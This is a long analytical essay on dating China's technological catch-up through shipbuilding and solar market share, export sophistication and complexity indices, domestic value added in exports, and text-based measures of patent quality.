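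The catch-up date is latest for the ships that are hardest to build. South Korea's three big yards have around 70% of the market for LNG carriers, according to an industry estimate cited by the maritime site Sea and Job. The source is weak, but the figure is consistent with Chinese reports. The Shanghai yard Hudong-Zhonghua had 57 LNG carriers on order at the end of January 2026, which its chairman put at 21.89% of the world market and more than any other single yard (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Hudong-Zhonghua sees high-end shipbuilding as growth anchor* (2026)). That leaves China well short of first place as a country. The 5% discount also suggests that Korea leads, because buyers who pay more for a Korean LNG carrier presumably expect a better ship. The Star's *China rules the shipyards, South Korea leads in high-end builds* (2026) attributes Korea's position to decades of engineering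 experience.

China took the lead in shipbuilding by tonnage in 2010. Sixteen years later, it has still not caught up in large cruise ships, a European speciality that Chinese yards have only begun to build.

LNG carriers seem a better test than ships that run on alternative fuels, because buyers of LNG carriers still pay extra for the leader's product. Chinese yards won 68.5% of orders for alternative-fuel ships in 2024, and those ships are a newer technology than LNG carriers, but the category is very wide and includes ordinary container ships with a second fuel system.

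### Gaining share without better technology

Foreign competitors most often attribute China's share to subsidies. The OECD found that grants, tax concessions and cheap loans to shipbuilders came to about 2.5% of Chinese firms' revenues in 2024, against 0.2% in its member countries. That difference would cover less than half of even the 5% discount on LNG carriers. Subsidised steel adds to the advantage, since Chinese steelmakers receive fifteen times as much support relative to revenue as those in OECD countries. Chinese yards also benefit from lower wages, as manufacturing workers in South Korea earn more than three times as much as those in China. Low wages are a legitimate advantage, but they don't make a yard better at building ships.

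Protected demand at home matters less in shipbuilding and solar than in high-speed rail. More than two-thirds of the tonnage that Chinese yards delivered in 2025 went to foreign owners. Even if Chinese owners bought only Chinese ships, China still led the rest of the world market with a share of about 43%, short of a majority, while South Korea had at most about a third. Early demand for Chinese solar cells was almost entirely foreign. In 2007 China made 1,193 megawatts of cells but installed only about 20 megawatts of panels. EnergyTrend credits the boom in Chinese production lines to Germany, which from 2004 paid its power companies a generous subsidy to buy solar electricity.

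Low prices better explain solar's later years. Factories around the world could have made 1,405 gigawatts of modules in 2024, with 83% of that capacity in China, but they made only 728. The leading manufacturers shipped record volumes that year and reported losses of $4 billion, according to PV Tech's *Top ten solar manufacturers ship 500GW modules in 2024*. China's industry association has since tried to end the price war. Some of the rise in China's share of world output, from 67% in 2020 to 86% in 2024, therefore came from firms selling below cost, which is a reason not to use a threshold as high as 80%.

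Foreign-owned factories can make market share even more misleading, because official figures count output where it is produced. Mexico has the world's highest location quotient for motor vehicles, 3.94, and 5.6% of world output, but no car company of its own. Vietnam's quotient for computers and electronics is 8.73, largely because of plants owned by Samsung, Intel and LG. By share alone, both countries look like successful latecomers. China's figures have also included foreign plants, notably the car joint ventures.

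Counting solar panels by where they are made can also understate China's share, because Chinese firms have invested heavily in factories in Malaysia and Vietnam. But those two countries made about 27 gigawatts of modules in 2024, so even if Chinese firms owned every plant there, counting that output as Chinese would raise China's share only from 86% to 90%.

### Learning from scale

There is a good argument for giving market share more weight in dating catch-up. A firm that makes more of a product gets more practice at making it and can spread the cost of research over more units. Machinery suppliers also set up nearby to be close to their customers. On this view, it hardly matters whether subsidies or low wages won the first orders, because high volume later produces a technical lead.

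Solar panels are the best case for dating catch-up by market share. According to the IEA, making panels in China in 2022 cost 10% less than in India, 20% less than in the United States and 35% less than in Europe. The IEA credits Chinese policy with enabling economies of scale and continuous innovation, and says this contributed to a fall in costs of more than 80%. The cost comparison is weak evidence of learning, because the IEA attributes the regional differences to energy, labour, investment and overheads, and cheap coal power would produce some of them without any learning.

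According to the same report, the emissions from making each unit of solar capacity have halved since 2011, partly because manufacturers used materials and energy more efficiently. This is more persuasive evidence, because cheap electricity can't explain the gains in efficiency. LONGi's record also came partly from production experience. The company raised its cell efficiency by 1.55 percentage points in sixteen months using industrial equipment.

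The order of events also fits the idea that countries learn from scale, since the lead in output came before the records. But much else happened over those fifteen years, including a large expansion of Chinese research in general. A proper test would need industries where a country gained scale and then failed to learn. Mexico's car industry may be one, which suggests that the firms that own the designs learn from scale, but the country where the factories stand may not.

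Shipbuilding is the more awkward case, because Chinese-owned yards have had the largest volume in the world since 2010, yet Korean yards still build most of the LNG carriers. The OECD describes the Chinese yards as strengthening their position in gas carriers and moving into large cruise ships. Solar firms took fifteen years to go from first place to the efficiency record, and a forecast for ships based on that interval would have had China leading by 2025.

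## Dating catch-up by export complexity and domestic content

Economists often judge how advanced a country's products are by looking at its exports, because they reason that a country selling the same goods as rich countries has probably learned some of what they know. This method dates China's catch-up very early, since by 1992 it was already exporting like a country with more than six times its income. But many of its most advanced-looking exports consisted largely of foreign parts. An estimate published in 2008 put the Chinese share of the value of its electronics exports at about 30% or less.

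### Comparative advantage and export sophistication

A country has a revealed comparative advantage in a product if the product takes up a larger share of its exports than of the world's:

revealed comparative advantage = (country's exports of the product ÷ country's total exports) ÷ (world exports of the product ÷ total world exports)

Revealed comparative advantage is the location quotient applied to exports. If phones make up 75% of a country's exports and 50% of the world's, the country's revealed comparative advantage in phones is 1.5. The advantage is "revealed" because economists infer it from what the country sells, without measuring its costs.

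Rodrik (2006), in *What's So Special about China's Exports?*, used this ratio in a measure that he had developed with Ricardo Hausmann. The first step gives every product an income level, which is the average income of the countries that export it:

product sophistication = sum over countries of (country's weight × its income per person)

country's weight = its revealed comparative advantage in the product ÷ the sum of all countries' revealed comparative advantages in it

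The second step averages these values over everything a country exports:

export sophistication = sum over products of (product's share of the country's exports × product sophistication)

Weighting by comparative advantage instead of export volume makes small, poor countries count when a product matters a lot to them. The world figures cancel out of the weights, so the calculation needs only incomes and each country's export shares. Here it is for an invented world of three countries and three products:

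| | Income per person | Shirts | Phones | Machine tools | Export sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | $40,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | $27,600 |
| Middle-income country | $16,000 | 25% | 50% | 25% | $21,350 |
| Poor country | $4,000 | 75% | 25% | 0% | $11,050 |
| Product sophistication | | $7,000 | $23,200 | $32,000 | |

The phone shares are 50, 50 and 25, which add up to 125, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The value for phones is 0.4 × $40,000 + 0.4 × $16,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $23,200. The poor country's exports are three-quarters shirts and one-quarter phones, so the value for its exports is 0.75 × $7,000 + 0.25 × $23,200 = $11,050, which is 2.8 times its own income.

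### The Economic Complexity Index

Export sophistication is a circular measure because it uses income to rate products and is then compared with income. The Economic Complexity Index, which César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced in 2009, does not use income. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, describe how the index works.

The calculation starts by listing the products in which each country has a revealed comparative advantage above 1. A country's diversity is the number of products on its list, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries whose lists include it. An advanced economy should make many things, including some that few others can make.

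Neither count is enough alone. Few countries may export a mineral simply because few have deposits of it. The index therefore scores each product by the average score of its exporters, then scores each country by the average score of its products, and repeats this many times. Suppose that the rich country has an advantage in phones and machine tools, the middle-income country in shirts and phones, and the poor country only in shirts. Starting from diversity, the scores develop like this:

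| | Diversity | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 2 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Middle-income country | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Poor country | 1 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

The rich and middle-income countries start tied at two products each. Shirts then score 1.5, because a country with only one product also exports them, while phones and machine tools score 2, which puts the rich country ahead. Further rounds draw the scores closer together, so the last step rescales the remaining differences, with the average country at about zero. On 2024 data, Japan ranked first with 1.69 and Chad last with −3.52. Crude oil ranked 1,226th of 1,229 products, because many of its exporters sell little else.

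### Rodrik's finding and the objections to it

Rodrik calculated export sophistication from more than 5,000 products for 1992 to 2003. Richer countries tended to have more sophisticated exports, with a correlation of 0.83 in 1992, but China was far above the trend. Its income per person that year was 15% of the income level associated with its exports. By 2003 the figure was 35%, so its exports were still typical of a country almost three times as rich. Bangladesh, which also had plenty of labour and little capital, scored about half as high as China.

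Comparing the sophistication of China's exports with that of a leader's exports is a more useful way to date catch-up than comparing it with China's own income. It gives a much later date, since China was closing in on South Korea and Hong Kong but was still behind both in 2003. Dating catch-up from the income comparison would be a mistake, because it would show China catching up by 1992 at the latest and then falling back for a decade as its income grew faster than the sophistication of its exports. The location quotient has the same fault.

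Prices also suggest that China had not fully caught up. Even Rodrik's narrow product categories can include both cheap and expensive models. In 2003 China's exports of radio and television transmitters and cameras sold for an average of $62 each, compared with $259 for South Korea's. For telephone-line equipment the averages were $14 and $67. Some Chinese products, such as video recorders, sold for more than South Korea's. Rodrik accepted that Chinese electronics were often low-cost goods without much technical sophistication, but found it surprising that such a poor country could export them at all.

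An earlier analysis by the economist Adrian Wood had found the opposite. Skill-intensive goods made up 33% of China's manufactured exports in 1990, below the 40% expected from the country's resources. Rodrik replied that Wood had divided goods into only two groups, skill-intensive or not, and that a finer classification was more likely to pick up cases where countries share the work of making a product.

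Kumakura (2007), in *What's So Special about China's Exports? A Comment*, challenged Rodrik's original article. Yao (2009), in *Why Are Chinese Exports Not So Special?*, took the opposite view to Rodrik's and cited earlier research on vertical specialisation, in which each country carries out one stage of making a product.

Vertical specialisation is a serious problem for both export measures. Trade statistics record a phone at its full price as an export of the country that ships it, even if that country only assembled it. A finer classification can separate phones from phone parts, but it still doesn't show whether the exporter made the phone or just assembled it. Model rankings similarly credit a Chinese developer with an AI system even if it was trained on foreign chips or on a foreign model's outputs.

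### Processing trade and domestic value added

China had a separate customs regime for export assembly. Firms in this processing trade could import materials duty-free, but by law they had to export all their output. Sometimes a foreign client supplied the parts and kept ownership of them, but more often the Chinese plant bought them itself. Processing accounted for around 55% of China's exports from 2000 to 2007 (Kee and Tang, 2015, *Domestic Value Added in Exports*).

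Domestic value added is the part of an export's value created inside the exporting country. It includes wages, profits, the cost of capital and the domestic content of the materials. For a processing firm, it is easiest to calculate by subtraction:

domestic share = 1 − (imported materials ÷ exports) − (foreign content of materials bought locally ÷ exports)

The last term is necessary because a circuit board from a Chinese supplier may contain a Japanese chip. If a firm exports phones worth $100, spends $60 on imported parts, and buys local parts with $3 of foreign content, its domestic share is 37%. (The full formula also adds back any Chinese content in the imported parts, but for processing exports this is close to zero.)

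Domestic content is harder to calculate for a whole country. Many studies assume that an industry uses the same share of imported materials in its exports as in the goods it sells at home. This overstates the domestic content of Chinese exports, because processing firms relied on imports much more than other firms. In *How Much of Chinese Exports is Really Made In China?*, Koopman, Wang and Wei (2008) developed a method that accounts for processing trade. They found that domestic content was about 50% before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and over 60% afterwards. It was particularly low in industries usually considered sophisticated, such as electronic devices, at about 30% or less.

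Kee and Tang used customs and accounting records from individual firms instead, and got higher figures for processing exports and for exports as a whole:

| Exports | Koopman and colleagues | Kee and Tang, 2000 | Kee and Tang, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 50% before WTO entry, over 60% after | 65% | 70% |
| Processing | 40.8% | 46% | 55% |
| Ordinary | similar to Kee and Tang's | 92% | 90% |

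Kee and Tang attribute the difference to the input-output tables behind the lower estimates, which record what each industry buys from the others. China's statisticians compile these tables mainly from large firms, which tend to import more. Kee and Tang tested this explanation with the 2004 census of manufacturers, which gave a domestic share of 47.9% for processing exports. When they kept only firms with revenue above 300 million yuan, the threshold above which the tables include every firm, the share fell to 45.3%. Koopman and colleagues' estimate from the tables was 40.8%, close enough for statistical error to account for the remaining gap.

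The study's conclusion that firm size is enough to explain the 7.1-point gap seems too strong, since leaving out the smaller firms closed only 2.6 points of it. The study's figure for ordinary exports is also probably too high, because some exporters buy imported materials through other Chinese firms and so appear to use more domestic materials than they do. The true domestic share for all exports may well lie between the two sets of estimates. The rise in domestic content is more certain, since both methods show it.

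Kee and Tang found that domestic content rose because individual processing firms replaced imported materials with domestic ones, not because Chinese wages went up or China moved into industries that import less. The average firm's domestic share rose by 15 percentage points in seven years. These firms could still import parts duty-free, so they weren't buying in China to avoid tariffs. Their switch is good evidence that suppliers in China had become competitive.

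But some of those suppliers were foreign-owned. Kee and Tang credit the change partly to foreign investment, which increased the variety of materials made in China and lowered their prices. Their measure also counts a foreign-owned exporter's profits as domestic value, because the work takes place in China. Domestic value added therefore excludes imported parts, but it can't show whether Chinese-controlled firms designed the rest.

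Governments can also raise domestic content by requiring it. China typically required foreign carmakers to reach 70% local content within three years, so a high share in that industry did not necessarily mean that the parts were good. Whether carmakers keep buying local parts after the rule ends is a better test. The economist John Sutton, whose study Rodrik cites, found that none of the foreign carmakers planned to return to imported parts once China phased out the requirement, because they considered their local suppliers better on the combination of cost and quality.

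Even without such rules, high domestic content is a poor sign of leadership. A country that sews shirts from its own cotton can score above 90%. As production has spread across borders, domestic content has fallen in most countries, including those with very advanced industries. It is more useful for correcting export figures than for measuring catch-up.

### Wang and Wei's contrary evidence

In *What Accounts for the Rising Sophistication of China's Exports?*, Wang and Wei (2008) used product-level data from different Chinese cities and found that neither processing trade nor foreign-invested firms played an important part in the growing overlap between China's exports and those of high-income countries. If processing trade had driven the overlap, the cities that did more of it should have accounted for much of the increase. The main causes seemed to be better education and skills, and the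 high-tech zones where the government offered tax breaks.

This makes it hard to dismiss the rise in sophistication as assembly. Wang and Wei, with a third economist, also estimated the domestic content of electronics at 30% or less, so they knew about the foreign content.

The two results are compatible because the overlap depends on which kinds of product a city exports, while domestic content depends on how much of each product's value comes from China. A city with skilled workers and a high-tech zone could start exporting many new products without making their most valuable parts. Processing could also be very common without explaining why the overlap grew faster in some cities than in others.

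Wang and Wei found that processing trade and foreign firms contributed significantly to higher prices within product categories. This makes price a weaker test of Chinese skill, because a phone with a better imported chip sells for more even if the work done in China is the same.

### Assembled electronics and premature dates

The invented poor country shows how much assembly can distort the figures. Suppose it opens plants that put together imported phone parts, and phones rise from 25% to 75% of its exports while shirts fall to 25%. With the product values unchanged, its export sophistication jumps from $11,050 to $19,150, about 90% of the middle-income country's. (Rodrik also held product values fixed over time. Recalculating them would lower the value of phones, since a poor country now exports so many, but the country's score would still reach about $15,800.)

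The Economic Complexity Index is no more reliable here. Once the poor country has a comparative advantage in phones as well as shirts, its list of such products is identical to the middle-income country's, so the two get the same score. The Fitness-Complexity algorithm, which Chacua and Hartog describe, may work better. It limits a product's complexity score according to the least competitive countries that export it, so the score for phones would fall a lot once poor countries were exporting them.

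Now suppose that 90% of the value of the country's shirts is domestic, but only 30% of the value of its phones. For every $100 of exports, shirts and phones each contain $22.50 of domestic value. Weighting the products by domestic value lowers the score from $19,150 to $15,100. This is still too high, because each dollar of domestic value in phones is scored as if fitting a screen took the same knowledge as designing a processor.

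Correcting for domestic content also changes the date at which one country overtakes another. If China's electronics exports draw level with a rival's but contain 30% domestic value, compared with the rival's 60%, China is exporting only half as much domestic value. If the ratio of Chinese exports to the rival's then grows by 20% a year and the domestic shares stay the same, China needs another 3.8 years to draw level in domestic value (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2). In reality the shares change, so a proper calculation would use each year's shares.

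The dating error for China's actual electronics exports is probably much more than four years. The raw export figures looked advanced in 1992, when Rodrik's data begin. More than a decade later, foreign companies still supplied much of the technology and dominated the industry's exports. Of the leading mobile phone producers in China that Rodrik lists, only TCL had no foreign investment. Most of the others were joint ventures with companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Samsung.

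Assembly may still have been a useful step towards leadership. Rodrik argues that electronics production was spreading from final assembly back into the supply chain, and that Chinese policy had pushed foreign firms to share technology with domestic ones. Kee and Tang's results fit that account. Chacua and Hartog point out that China, Vietnam and Poland all had more complex exports in the early 2000s than their incomes predicted, and went on to grow steadily. A sudden rise in export sophistication may therefore be a reasonable sign that an industry has begun to learn, but it comes far too early to mark leadership.

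### China's rank and its leading industries

China ranked 18th in Harvard's Economic Complexity Index on data for both 2021 and 2022. The United States was 14th in 2022, according to Harvard's *Atlas of Economic Complexity 10.0 brings new data and Product Space design*. China rose to 16th on 2023 data, one place behind the United States, according to Opportimes's *Singapore tops the 2023 Economic Complexity Index* (2025). It had been 24th in 2013. Harvard's *Vietnam and China poised to lead global growth*, which announced the 2024 figures, gives no rank for China but quotes the project's director as saying the country is still more complex than its income would predict.

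A difference of a few places in complexity rankings means little. The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC) ranked China 22nd out of 133 countries on 2022 data, four places lower than Harvard did. The two use different product classifications, and the OEC's is more detailed.

China ranks 16th even though, by ITIF's count, it leads the world in output in seven of ten advanced industries. One reason is that the index does not account for the size of an industry once a product is on a country's list. Slovenia and Hungary both ranked above China in 2023, and neither is a large producer by world standards. The country score is also an average, so every simple product in which China has a comparative advantage lowers it, and China still exports many simple goods alongside its solar panels and ships.

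Large exporters also need a larger share of a product's world exports before it counts, because that share must exceed their share of all world exports. A country that supplies 15% of all exports needs more than 15% of a product's exports, while one that supplies 1% needs only slightly more than 1%. The larger country could be the world's biggest exporter of an advanced machine, with 14% of the market, and the machine still wouldn't count. Home sales don't count, so China's high-speed trains probably add little to its score.

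A high complexity score also doesn't mean that a product is new. The most complex product on the 2024 list was photographic plates and film, ahead of machinery for making semiconductors. Film scores high because the countries with an advantage in it also tend to make many other difficult things, but taking the lead in film today would not put a country at the technological frontier.

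## Dating catch-up by patent quality

Export data can't separate a new product from an old one that is hard to make. Patents look more promising because a patent office should grant one only for an invention that nobody has described before. New inventions can still be trivial, so researchers who compare countries try to weight patents by quality before counting them. The weighting matters a great deal for China. Its patent office first granted more patents than the American one in 2015 (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024, *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*), but most measures of quality give later dates for catch-up, or none.

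### Targets, subsidies and unexamined applications

From 2000 to 2019, the number of invention patents granted in China grew by 23.5% a year, compared with 4.3% in the United States. Invention patents are the Chinese equivalent of ordinary American patents, and most studies leave out utility models and design patents. Some of this growth came from government policy. In *China's Tech Power is Overrated*, Lipton writes that local governments received explicit patent targets after 2006, and that universities, companies and individuals met them by filing minor variations on existing technology. Boeing and colleagues say subsidies and tax cuts also distorted patenting, and suspect that overworked, poorly paid examiners let weak applications through.

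Filing is also cheap. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Creating the China Patent Dataset* that an applicant pays 900 yuan to file, then has about three years to pay another 2,500 yuan for an examination before the application lapses. Many local governments and companies appear to reward applications instead of grants. An applicant who only wants the reward can therefore stop after the first payment, and the application will still appear in the databases.

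The European Patent Office's research database lists some Chinese invention applications more than once. It had 18.5 million entries for 13.7 million applications, so counting entries would overstate Chinese patenting by about 35%.

China has more recently tried to improve the quality of its inventors' patent filings, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US battle, quietly but fiercely, on yet another tech front*. Patent counts are therefore unreliable in the other direction too, since filings could slow because officials have changed the incentives rather than because Chinese firms are inventing less.

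### Citations and filings abroad

The traditional measure of a patent's quality is the number of later patents that cite it, since a widely cited patent has presumably influenced other inventors. Citation counts work reasonably well for ranking patents from one office and one period, but they are badly suited to dating China's catch-up.

Most citations arrive within seven years of the application, so recent patents have too few to show their quality. The delay is worse in China, where researchers can see a patent's references only once the patent office has granted it. Chinese patents also tend to cite the first publication of an earlier application instead of the final grant, so a researcher who searches only for the grant number will miss those citations.

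A more basic objection to citation counts is that citation practices differ between patent offices. Suppose American patents cite an average of twenty earlier American patents, and Chinese patents an average of five earlier Chinese ones. If patenting grows equally fast in both countries, American patents will receive four times as many citations even if the inventions are equally influential. *The rise of China's technological power* (Bergeaud and Verluise, 2022) rejected citation counts for this reason.

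Many patent citations don't reflect influence. Applicants, lawyers and examiners list earlier patents on the front page to establish whether the invention deserves protection. Verluise (2022), in *Trois essais sur la diffusion de l’innovation*, describes a project that extracted 64 million citations from the body text of American patents, which inventors are more likely to have written themselves. A patent's count of these citations correlated surprisingly weakly with its front-page count. For China, Boeing and colleagues point to one study that found no relation between a patent's citations and its auction price, and to another in which only citations from foreign patents were associated with higher research spending.

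Filing in several countries costs money, so a firm that protects an invention in China, the United States and Europe probably expects it to be valuable. Foreign offices also examine the application by their own rules, which removes much of the effect of Chinese patent targets.

But the resulting sample is tiny, because only about 1% of Chinese patents have an American or European counterpart, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026). Firms also choose where to file according to where they sell. A maker of high-speed trains with few customers abroad has little reason to patent there, however good its trains are. A phone company that starts exporting will file abroad more often even if its inventions stay the same. Some Chinese firms may also avoid publishing their progress for fear of American sanctions. And international applications can be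 numerous. In 2023, Chinese inventors filed some 14,000 more of them than Americans did.

### Novelty and influence in the text

Newer studies analyse the wording of patents. Most build on a method that Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy published in 2021. It treats a patent as important if its wording differs from that of earlier patents, which indicates novelty, and resembles that of later ones, which indicates influence.

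Boeing and colleagues applied a version of this to Chinese patents in 2024. A language model turned each abstract into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two lists is at most 1, when they point in the same direction. The score, which the economists treat as a logarithm, is then a subtraction:

importance = average similarity to patents of the next three years − average similarity to patents of the previous three years

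The 2025 version of *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues) uses two invented histories to show why comparing patents by meaning is better than matching their words. In the first, every patent concerns horse carriages until electric cars replace them. In the second, the earlier patents concern automobiles. The phrase "electric car" shares no words with either predecessor, so a word count would treat both changes as equally large. The language model gives electric cars a similarity of 0.90 to horse carriages and 0.93 to automobiles. If all later patents concern electric cars, the first electric car scores 0.10 in the first history and 0.07 in the second. This difference of 0.03 is large because similarities between real patents have a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

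The subtraction ignores other patents filed at the same time. If a thousand firms file nearly identical patents just before a field moves their way, all of them score highly. The 2025 version therefore treats each field as having a centre, the average meaning of its patents, and asks which patents account for its movement. In simplified form:

next centre = memory × current centre + sum over current patents of (importance × patent's position)

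"Memory" is how much of the old centre persists. A patent gets a high importance score if the field moves in its direction after allowing for the pull of other patents. The full model also includes the pull of American patents and of neighbouring fields.

Some evidence supports these scores as a measure of patent quality. Among Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007, each additional patent in the top 2% by importance was associated with 0.40% higher productivity, compared with 0.14% for a patent in the top 2% by citations. However, this period ended before most of China's patenting boom.

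*Which companies are ahead in frontier innovation on critical technologies?* (García-Herrero, Krystyanczuk and Schindowski, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, uses a stricter test. It calls a patent a radical novelty if its idea has no match in any patent granted since 1979 and then appears in at least five later patents. It used a language model to search the abstracts of American, European and international filings from 2019 to 2023. It left out patents filed only in China because subsidies had inflated their number.

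Few patents count as radical novelties. The Chinese search company Baidu had 11,879 AI patents, of which 0.33%, or about 39, were radical novelties. Stanley Robotics, a French firm, had six among only 63. Counting only radical novelties can lower or raise China's position. China published far more AI patents than the United States in 2023, but the United States had more radical novelties. In semiconductors the United States had more patents, yet China seems to have taken the lead in radical novelties by 2023, according to Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China’s critical-tech innovation push?* (2025).

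That lead in chips has two large qualifications. The comparison includes only China, the United States and the European Union, so it omits South Korea and Taiwan. It also excludes improvements to known techniques, which are much of chipmakers' work. ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, does not appear among the top ten European firms. *Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that China's novelties are mostly in memory, displays and manufacturing, while American firms lead in chip design.

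All text measures depend on how the software represents the text. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, a study of over 11 million American patents, found that representing the same patents in different ways can lead to opposite conclusions about whether inventions are becoming more alike.

Pooling two countries' patents can also bias the comparison between them. Suppose patents from the same country have an average similarity of 0.92 because of shared wording, and patents from different countries 0.90. If Chinese patents make up 20% of the earlier pool and 60% of the later one, a Chinese patent with nothing new in it scores +0.008 and an equally unoriginal American patent scores −0.008. China would appear to be ahead simply because its patenting had grown faster. Researchers can prevent this by giving each country a fixed weight in both periods.

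### Why the main studies disagree

Bergeaud and Verluise studied six technologies: 3D printing, blockchain, computer vision, genome editing, hydrogen storage and self-driving vehicles. They trained software to find the relevant patents and counted them by patent office. China roughly matched the United States in number of patents in the late 2010s, and it had 80% of blockchain patents. When they weighted each patent by its novelty and influence, China's rise was less steep. By this measure, China had reached the level of Europe and Japan in most of the six technologies, but not that of the United States.

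The study compares patent offices, so its Chinese patents include some filed by foreign companies. The share from domestic applicants grew, but foreign companies' patents still contributed some of the measured quality.

Boeing and colleagues (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion from all invention patents filed in China between 1985 and 2019. On average, the patents that advanced their fields did so by less and less over time. Fields were changing more slowly, and the change was "narrower", meaning that knowledge from neighbouring fields had less influence. The number of breakthrough patents kept growing, but its annual growth rate fell from 15–20% around 2000 to roughly 4–7% by the end of the period.

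In contrast, *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in quality relative to American patents. The researchers assembled almost 14 million domestic Chinese patent publications, selected those in technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical, and applied four text-based measures of quality. An earlier presentation, *Sputnik Moments* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2025), describes three approaches. The first looks for new word pairs that later patents reuse. The second identifies the top tenth of each country's patents by the Kelly method, and the third applies that method to Chinese and American patents together.

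| Study | Patents | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeaud and Verluise | Six frontier technologies | Other patent offices | Level with Europe and Japan in most |
| Boeing and colleagues, 2024 | All fields, 1985–2019 | Earlier Chinese patents | Average importance fell from 2000 to 2010, then rose |
| Boeing and colleagues, 2025 | All fields, 1985–2019 | Earlier Chinese patents | Important patents became steadily less important |
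| Lerner and colleagues | Critical technologies | American patents | No relative decline |

The results in the last two rows can both be true. If patents became less innovative in China and the United States at the same pace, Chinese patents would show a decline against their own past but not against US patents. Boeing and colleagues attribute part of the Chinese decline to a global trend. The selection of fields could also matter, because critical technologies attract research money and competition, so their patents could maintain their quality while those for furniture or packaging get worse.

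The two middle rows are more troubling, because the same economists studied patents from the same office over the same years and found opposite trends after 2010. The main change was the measure. The 2025 score is sensitive to crowding because it divides the credit for each field's movement among all the patents that might explain it. If 100 equally good patents account for a given movement, each gets a hundredth of the credit, and if 700 do, each gets a seven-hundredth. The average Chinese patent in 2005 had around 100 others in its class and year, and by 2019 it had about seven times as many.

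Crowding can't fully explain the fall in the average patent's importance, because Boeing and colleagues also found that each field's centre moved less over time. But the fall is poor evidence that China as a whole was inventing less. The number of breakthroughs is more useful than the average for dating catch-up, since a country does not lose its best inventions when its firms file more bad patents.

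Dating catch-up requires knowing the level of Chinese patent quality relative to American, but Lerner and colleagues' finding of no relative decline concerns only the trend. A country whose patents had always been half as good as American ones would show the same result. The measure based on each country's own top tenth can't show the level either, because every country has a top tenth. Scores pooled across countries could in principle show it, if they allowed for the faster growth of Chinese filing.

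The selection of critical technologies may also favour Chinese patents that resemble American ones. Lerner and colleagues identified the technologies from the classes and phrases in patents linked to American defence funding. A Chinese patent for an unusual approach, written in unfamiliar words, could fall outside the sample.

Of these studies, only Bergeaud and Verluise's compares levels of quality directly, and it finds that China had caught up with Europe and Japan by about 2020. None of the studies gives a year in which Chinese patents as a whole became as good as American ones.

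### Chinese science in Chinese patents

As a country moves from imitation to leadership, it should rely less on foreign research and have more of its own to draw on. In a 2026 paper, Lerner and colleagues found that the critical technologies and years with more quality-weighted Chinese patents also had more top scientific articles from China, and that this relation was closer than in the United States. ITIF's *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* draws a stronger conclusion from that paper, that Chinese patents in several technologies are closer to the frontier than American ones.

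To trace where the science in Chinese patents came from, Chen and Esposito searched machine translations of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents for scientific phrases such as "layered oxide structure". They then looked for earlier papers with the same phrases and assigned each paper to the country of its last author. If a phrase in a patent appears in ten earlier papers, of which four are Chinese and two American, China gets 0.4 of the credit and the United States 0.2. They could not rely on citations because Chinese patents tend to cite Chinese-language papers, and few from before 2010 have usable references.

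By this measure, China's share of the science behind its own patents rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17%, and China's has been larger since 2021. The result survives several checks:

| Phrases in Chinese patents filed in 2025 | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | 26% | 17% |
| Only papers in journals with an impact factor above 10 | 27% | 22% |
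| Pairs of phrases | 33% | 14% |
| Combinations of four or more phrases | 41% | 12% |
| Critical technologies only | 24% | 18% |
| Phrases over ten years old, by country of first use | 3% | 41% |
| Newer phrases, by country of first use | 46% | 12% |

Translation seems to make little difference. For inventions patented in both countries, the Chinese share was 23% using the translated Chinese text and 21% using the American version.

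The last two rows count only the country where a phrase first appeared. For newer phrases, China passed the United States in 2017, four years earlier than in the main measure, but for older phrases China has made almost no progress. Most phrases in Chinese patents are old. China's overall share rose mainly because its scientists now publish a lot about ideas that began in other countries.

The database of papers ends in January 2024. Under the study's rules, a patent filed in 2025 can match papers published up to 2024, but almost all papers from 2024 are missing. The list of phrases ends in 2023, so an idea first named in 2024 can't be found, and the patent data for 2025 are incomplete. These gaps don't affect the crossing in 2021, but they probably make China's share in 2025 too low, since China was by then the largest producer of papers.

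Conference papers are a more serious omission for some fields. The study includes only papers in journals above a minimum impact factor, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Its finding that Chinese AI patents draw more on Chinese than on American science is therefore less secure than the same finding for materials.

The growth of Chinese publishing is harder to deal with. If inventors everywhere drew evenly on the world's papers, China's share would rise as it published more, without any change in how Chinese inventors worked. The larger gap for combinations of phrases doesn't rule this out, because combinations match newer papers than single phrases do, and newer papers are more often Chinese. Applying the method to American patents would be a good check. If China's share rose as much there, the measure would mostly be tracking the number of Chinese papers.

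Self-reliance also differs from leadership, since an isolated country with backward industry could draw entirely on its own research. Some of the newer phrases in the 46% share may come from the inventors' own articles, because Chinese universities publish papers and also file many patents. Foreign inventors' use of Chinese work is better evidence of leadership, because they can choose among all the world's sources. Bergeaud and Verluise found that far more American patents cited Chinese ones in 2019 than in the 2000s, especially in genome editing and blockchain. They also found that China's most radical patents still relied heavily on basic discoveries from American and European laboratories.

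### The replication lag and the observation window

Bruegel has used radical novelties to estimate a time lag. For each one, its researchers retrospectively measured how long after publication a similar technology appeared in patents from another region.

Chinese inventors repeated American or European novelties in AI after about six months on average. They repeated American novelties in chips about half as fast, which implies a lag of around a year. EU inventors took 18 to 24 months to repeat American or Chinese novelties in AI, chips or quantum computing. *Radical novelties in critical technologies and spillovers* (2025), the working paper that reports these figures, calls the fast transmission between China and the United States surprising given American export controls.

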